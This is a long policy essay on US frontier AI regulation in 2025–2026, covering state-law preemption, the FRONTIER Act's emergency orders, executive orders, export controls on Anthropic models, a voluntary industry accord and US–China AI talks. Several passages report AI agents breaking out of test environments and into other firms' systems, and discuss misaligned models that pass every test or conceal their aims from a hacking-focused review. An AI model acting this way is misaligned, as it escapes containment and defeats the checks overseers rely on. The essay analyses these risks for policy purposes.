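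Republicans tried again within months. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language to block enforcement. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They dropped the plan after some Republicans pushed for a compromise that would let states keep laws protecting children or preventing fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

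### Pressure from the executive branch

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also makes states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" ineligible for federal broadband money not used to build networks. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as saying that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an order can't repeal a statute. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. By the end of November 2026, no ruling had settled the question.

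The order still stands, and it has worked mainly by putting pressure on states. Colorado rewrote its AI act before a court could rule on the Justice Department's suit, and Utah's frontier bill died after the White House objected. But New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws after Trump signed the order. The threat of lawsuits and lost broadband money seems to have mattered most where legislators already had doubts or belonged to the president's party.

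In a legislative framework released on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens" on AI. States would keep their general consumer and child protection laws, their control over where companies build data centers, and rules for their own use of AI. The White House also opposed creating any federal body with broad power to regulate AI, so its plan would have removed state rules on frontier models without creating a regulator to replace them.

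Senator Marsha Blackburn offered more in return in her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Besides the protections Lennett describes, it includes a title that would make developers liable for harm to businesses and consumers. Congress has passed neither her bill nor the White House's framework.

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission tried another way to override state AI laws. Its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement's theory, federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's original AI act "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", even though Congress never said so. But no federal statute regulates the development of frontier models, so it is hard to see what a safety reporting law would conflict with. Colorado had also replaced its original act seven weeks before the vote. The statement was still a proposal at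 the end of November, and courts would not have to accept its reasoning even if the commission adopted it.

### The first bipartisan draft

On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, in exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

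Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish federalizing the laws from preempting them. Brad Carson, co-founder of the Public First super PAC network and head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

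Many others also objected. The labor federation AFL-CIO opposed any limit on the states' power to protect workers. On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, warning that technology companies "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reported that Representative Ted Lieu of California and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two large technology trade groups supported the draft, but other industry groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Trahan and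 Obernolte then revised the part on frontier AI and introduced it separately.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as the state laws. It places more duties on larger developers. The table follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and each level also includes the duties listed above it.

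| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
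| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed verifier, with continuing access to company records, to judge whether its protections are adequate |

The bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways. It would impose fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. Developers would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, which would probably have included the Hugging Face breach. The verifiers would judge whether a company's protections are good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor only checks whether the company has complied with the law. But the verifiers' standard is less reassuring, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its AI to cure many diseases could use those benefits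 to justify a very large risk.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power no state has. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. After a written finding, the secretary could issue a final order for another 90 days and renew it as long as the evidence still supported it. The company could ask for a hearing and then go to court, but filing suit would not suspend the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

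A 45-day order followed by a 90-day one would together last about four and a half months, more than the two months of regulatory delay that Lifland requires for his C+ tier. But each order applies to one developer, so its rivals could continue. The secretary would also have to find that a catastrophe was already possible or imminent. If a misaligned model behaved well in every test, as Kokotajlo fears, the government might never have enough evidence to make that finding.

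The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. There is a good reason for this. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, criticized an earlier federal response to a frontier model because officials had improvised it from doubtful legal powers and given the company no due process. But the clause would also prevent a president alarmed about the whole industry from using other emergency powers to stop the industry because of such a risk.

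### How far Section 9(b) reaches

The ceiling, in Section 9(b), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws states have already passed. Unlike the June draft, Section 9 has no expiry date.

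Section 9 also covers more developers than the rest of the bill. The federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the section defines a developer as any organization that builds, trains or owns an AI model. States therefore could not require smaller developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and the federal government would not require it either. This gap would matter more as more efficient training reduced the computing power needed to build dangerous models. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it.

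ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption. It also complained that employees would have no channel for reporting violations, though California and Illinois provide one. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) nevertheless called the bill the strongest federal regulation of AI yet proposed. That is fair if it means bipartisan proposals, but Sanders's bills would do far more to slow AI.

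In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", and the sponsors did not present the bill as a sacrifice. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its test environment, but argued for transparency and accountability. The sponsors had been working on the bill before that news, so the breach strengthened their argument but did not prompt the bill. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September 9.

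### Trahan's rewrite

The election weakened the case for the July compromise. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework rather than Trahan's deal with Obernolte. On November 19, with Democrats about to take control, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

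Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version of the leading House bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The disclosure and audit requirements would be the first in the bill to address automated AI research directly, the stage at which Plans C and D would need time. As reported, a company approaching that stage would have to inform the government but would not have to wait. Amodei's proposed delay of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one would go further.

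Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. A floor would deny the technology industry and the White House what they most wanted from a federal law, and create new disputes. If one state required faster incident reports than the federal law, and another required weaker audits but protected more whistleblowers, someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

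At a debate in Washington on December 1, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, said states should keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that he plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who leads the computer industry association, said his goal was a consistent national approach and not preemption "for its own sake". If all three meant what they said, a strict federal law on catastrophic risk could satisfy them, though Schruers would probably accept a much weaker law than Butler would.

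### Bills that would go further

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate. It would require evaluations of frontier systems before release, including tests for loss of control and for scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. It would also penalize companies that did not comply. The bill is stricter than the FRONTIER Act because it would make testing a condition of release for every covered system, without waiting for an emergency. But a pre-release requirement may do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

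Sanders's bills to halt data center construction and ban superintelligence remain the most restrictive proposals. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has made a more moderate request for mandatory incident reports, liability rules, and government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is broader than that authority because it would also cover development and internal use.

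Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, made a less prominent proposal. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, from June 2026, contains his proposed antitrust exemption for companies that share information about AI security risks or coordinate delays to reduce those risks. It would have removed part of the legal obstacle to joint pacing that Amodei described in September. The exemption would have let companies agree to slow down together without requiring them to, and it would have cost the government almost nothing.

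### Counting the members who are concerned

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French think tank that advises governments on AI risk, reported in mid-2026 that 40 members of Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He ranks policymakers by how far they have moved from first considering the problem to acting on it. Level 0 means roughly that someone has had a serious conversation about the danger. He put the 40 members' public comments at Level 0 or 1 and counted about three members at Level 3, the highest. He named Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders, who had all introduced bills, as examples of stronger action.

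The count probably reflects how few members had engaged with the problem, but the method is imprecise. A senator who welcomed artificial general intelligence as a way to beat China could be among the 40 without worrying about losing control of it. Segerie also assigned the levels himself, and he acknowledges an interest, since he argues for more funding for the kind of advocacy his organization does.

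His growth rate doesn't fit his own figures. He wrote that the number had risen from a handful in early 2023 and was doubling about every five and a half months. Growing from five members in early 2023 to 40 by mid-2026 takes three doublings, or about one a year. At the faster rate, the number would have passed the total membership of Congress by then. The faster rate could describe only a recent part of the trend.

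The count also predates the Hugging Face breach and an election that replaced many members. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They want to reduce AI's dangers while preserving American leadership, and plan to help write bills. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, members will use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out what happened and advise Congress.

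That could speed up Congress's response to the next break-in, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas or bring a bill to a vote. Joining one also requires very little of a member, so its size is better evidence of interest than of political will. A better test of political will would be how many of its Republicans support a bill that Trump opposes.

### What the next Congress could pass

The new Democratic majorities can block a ceiling or a moratorium without Republican help, but passing a law is much harder. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democratic senators would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat supported the bill, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican sponsors, and Trahan's rewrite may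 have none.

In December 2020, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for online platforms, and Congress overrode him. Republicans were willing to oppose him over a bill that paid the military. A modest AI provision in such a bill would have a better chance of passing than a separate AI law, as the Republicans who wanted preemption also recognized in 2025.

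Democrats also have to decide who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen for the Democratic leadership on December 1. Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, and Schumer has not taken a position on one.

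Incident reports, independent audits and whistleblower protections have the best chance of winning enough Republican votes, because both parties have supported versions of them in the House or in state legislatures. These measures would give the government more information but would not require companies to slow training. Congress could also create a federal power to stop a dangerous model, since three House Republicans sponsored a bill with such a power in July. But their bill would let the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire, decide whether to use it.

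## The Trump administration's stance on frontier AI risk

In June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce forced two frontier models off the market without waiting for Congress to give him that power. They were back within three weeks. But Plan B requires the US government to hold its own companies back for one to three years, and President Trump began his second term by moving in the opposite direction.

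### Less regulation, but some testing

In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry, to make companies report their largest training runs. His order didn't let officials block a model, so the government mainly lost access to information when Trump revoked it.

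In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test frontier models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models by voluntary agreement with developers, but focuses on risks the administration considers demonstrable, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models and opposes foreign rules that might burden American companies.

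The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. The text that Chiang reproduces calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance a national security imperative. Trump issued three orders with the plan, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The orders sped up data center construction, promoted exports of American AI, and told federal agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral.

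The plan nevertheless kept some of Biden's concerns. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but did not require developers to wait for the results before releasing a model. It also recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems. On biosecurity, it proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, but screening was still not mandatory a year later.

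### The order that followed Mythos

The White House went further because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that by late May 2026 it had an order ready and had invited leading AI executives to the signing. Trump called off the signing on May 21, saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

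The main dispute was over how long the government could examine a model before its release. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the objectors included David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. On June 2, Trump signed a version allowing 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the signed order also gives a consulting role to the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs CAISI.

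McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can choose whether to give the government early access and then share the model with trusted partners, who use it to protect critical infrastructure. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance clearance for AI models.

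This order, like Biden's, aims to let the government see powerful models before the public does, which is why PPC Land considers their logic identical. But Biden's reporting rules were mandatory and also covered models that might evade human control. Trump's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026), which is unsurprising because it required little of them. Officials went over the finished framework with those three companies and Meta on August 3 and 4 (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their own AI agents, but the framework was still voluntary.

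### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models, his administration imposed a license requirement on two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using the models. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off American customers, but the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

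*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that immediately requires one company to have a license for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

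The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, but applied it to all foreigners. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under either, Commerce would have to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it work. Commerce has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

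The Commerce Department's best reply is that a foreign company could train its own model on a very large number of answers, a method called distillation. But the same rules let companies give compiled software to foreigners in the United States, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the controlled source code. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, a group of House members asked Commerce for its legal authority and its evidence. A legal technology company sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled.

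The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown the administration how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

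Some evidence suggests that hostility to Anthropic motivated the June letter. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. Rozenshtein also reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking capabilities. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that less than two weeks after the letter, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its release, the first request of its kind. This makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the only reason for the letter.

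OpenAI agreed to begin with about 20 partners, and its chief executive told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The restrictions had ended by July 8. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official then denied having given OpenAI permission, saying the company had never needed it. That was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

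Anthropic made lasting concessions to get its models back. In its June 30 letter, Commerce cited the company's promises to report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how to release future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The administration thus gained some influence over later releases, but it did not set a public standard that other developers could follow.

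Even this much intervention divided Trump's allies. Sacks had defended the action against Fable, but by the end of June he warned that restrictions on access departed from Trump's strategy of winning the race through innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios's *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### What a president can do without Congress

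Presidents have several other powers they might use against a frontier model. Most were created to address other problems, and some raise the same legal doubts as Lutnick's letter.

| Power | What it could do | Use on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export control letter to one company | Restrict foreign access, which may take a model offline everywhere | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30, 2026 |
| Export classification of model weights | Require a license to send weights abroad or share them with foreign employees | Biden's administration wrote a rule; Trump's rescinded it in May 2025 |
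| Economic sanctions | Block dealings with foreign nationals, though an exemption for "informational materials" may protect a model's answers | No known use to halt a US model |
| 2019 emergency order on information technology | Block technology linked to foreign adversaries; aimed at imports | No known use to halt a US model |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information and give government orders priority | Biden required reports on large training runs, until Trump's repeal |
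| Supply chain risk label | Keep a company out of military contracts | Anthropic, February 2026; the company sued |
| Informal request | Whatever the company will accept | GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 |

None of these clearly allows a president to stop a company from training a model or using it internally with American staff. Export controls on model weights would come closest, because they could restrict access for the many foreign researchers whom frontier developers employ. But Rozenshtein warns that such controls might exclude the people needed to fix a dangerous model. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* also argues that export controls work only on goods that pass through physical chokepoints, and software does not.

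A president who wanted Plan B would therefore probably need a new law granting powers at least as broad as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. But legal limits don't fully explain the administration's inaction. In June it was prepared to stretch export law to control who used a model. It made no comparable attempt to slow training and did not ask Congress for the power to do so.

### The September accord, clause by clause

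After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the administration turned to voluntary promises. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company undertook to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
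- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

The monitoring clause goes further than the June order because it covers alignment and applies during training. But a company that finds that its model is misaligned only has to fix the problem, and it may keep training in the meantime. OpenAI already had an internal safety group and a board committee, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised earlier that month to admit outside evaluators. The accord probably adds most to the commitments of Meta and xAI, which had made no such promise.

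The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to negotiate the joint slowdown that Amodei wants, but the accord does not mention the pace of development. Its last provision says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord has no penalties and does not establish who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson more accurately described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

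### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he had ordered agencies to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and securities regulator with no background in the technology industry. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better.

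The other members named in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped fund the campaign against strict AI rules. The FTC was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It can punish unfair or deceptive conduct, such as misleading customers about safeguards, but has no general power over how fast companies train their models.

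The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. In early December, the best evidence of what the Force would do was still Trump's founding instructions, the first of which was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

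### The argument from China

The administration's best argument against a slowdown is that American restraint would not bind China. Clayton argued this on grounds of safety as well as power. "Not being first increases the identified and unidentified risks," he said, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), whereas being first would help the government address them. If Chinese developers were less careful, an American pause could leave the most dangerous systems in their hands. This is a serious objection to a long unilateral pause.

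This argument is weaker against using part of a lead, or against Plan B, which would hold rivals back too. Trump's version also leaves out misalignment. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing of the accord, but an American company that lost control of its own system would not have won anything. He also argues that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, but that would not help if the AI itself were the problem.

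The administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with its argument that the race with China is too close for the government to take 90 days to examine a model. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China, but the administration had still offered China the means to catch up.

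### How far the administration will go

The administration has refused to slow AI development, but it has shown a limited willingness to restrict access to models it considers a threat to national security. Its June restrictions led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, an American company's flagship product, which Anthropic said had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This risked damaging confidence in the whole industry.

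These restrictions were still minor by the standards of the tiers. The Fable suspension lasted 18 days and the limits on GPT-5.6 about two weeks, both well short of Lifland's two-month threshold for C+. Neither measure prevented the companies from training stronger models. The Hugging Face breach was a better test of the administration's concern about misalignment, and the administration responded with a voluntary accord.

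A policy built around hacking could catch some misaligned systems, since the summer's agents revealed themselves by breaking into other companies' computers. But a test of hacking skill gives little indication of what a model will try to do, so a model that concealed its aims could get through the 30-day review undetected. Trump's term runs until January 20, 2029, just after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

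## What US–China relations allow

Plan A needs an agreement with China to limit frontier training, and Plan B needs the United States to lead China by one to three years. Pursuing Plan B can damage Plan A, because the chip controls that might lengthen the American lead are among Beijing's main complaints. By early December 2026 the two governments had begun to talk about AI safety but had not agreed on any limit to development, and by the usual measurements the American lead was well below Plan B's minimum.

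### From a trade deal to an AI dialogue

President Trump and Xi Jinping focused on trade when they met in South Korea in autumn 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies.

AI became a formal subject of US–China diplomacy in 2026. Trump visited Beijing on May 14 and 15, and a few days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the visit produced few major new deals and did not change the underlying competition.

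U.S. and Chinese officials discussed AI in September, during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. This was the two countries' first AI dialogue of Trump's second term. Biden administration officials had discussed AI risks with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the September talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries. No second round followed the Geneva meeting, so a promise to keep talking should not count for much until more talks take place.

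On September 25 the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it.

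It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said around November 10 that the two countries were still establishing the channel, in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to share best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Before leaving for China, he said they would advance the Dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on November 19, in a meeting of about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. If that conversation counts as the exchange, they met their deadline, but neither Bessent's remarks afterward nor the Chinese account of the meeting describes a separate working session with technical staff and an agenda.

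### Where the American and Chinese accounts differ

The September accounts agree on substance. According to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua also reported a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and a round of talks in November. They appeared in a list of eight outcomes that also covered trade, Iran and military cooperation.

The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but a Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The term itself hardly matters, but the White House had presented its own choice as a joint decision, which is a reason to read its later announcements with care.

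The November accounts differ more. Back in Washington on November 20, Trump said the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of the guardrails or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent was more specific the same day, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

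In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention guardrails or military operations. It is compatible with what Trump and Bessent announced, but it commits China to less.

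The military understanding extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover all major operations. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide what counts as a major operation. The understanding addresses how armed forces use AI, so a company could lose control of a model in its own laboratory without violating it.

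Trump's guardrails are also hard to reconcile with his remarks of the day before. At the APEC leaders' meeting he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The best reading is that he objects to international bodies but not to a bargain between two presidents. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a similar distinction in September, saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). That position doesn't rule out Plan A, which begins with Washington and Beijing, but it would make the other countries that Plan A eventually needs harder to bring in.

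### What China has done about frontier risk

Xi speaks about human control more consistently than Trump does. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi raised it at the White House in September and told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. In April 2025, Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

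China's rules are stricter than America's in one respect. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But the assessment mostly covers political and other unlawful content. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public, so they would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

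Chinese documents that address loss of control are mostly voluntary. Standards officials published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, and a second version in September 2025 gave more attention to AI escaping human control. Seventeen companies signed safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework for frontier models, with thresholds comparable to those of American developers. None of these measures requires a company to stop training. None of the three Chinese companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) received better than a D.

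China also promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This wins it users abroad, but a developer cannot recall such a model after discovering a danger. An agreement to limit training would have to settle whether companies could still release the weights of the models they train.

Xi's support for safety cooperation is not strong evidence of political will, for two reasons. China is behind in AI, so it would gain from any slowdown that also binds the United States, and talks about AI may help Beijing with its more immediate problem, American export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Xi may be sincere about human control, but he has not yet had to give anything up for it.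 Trump hasn't either, and the United States would give up more in an equal freeze because it is ahead.

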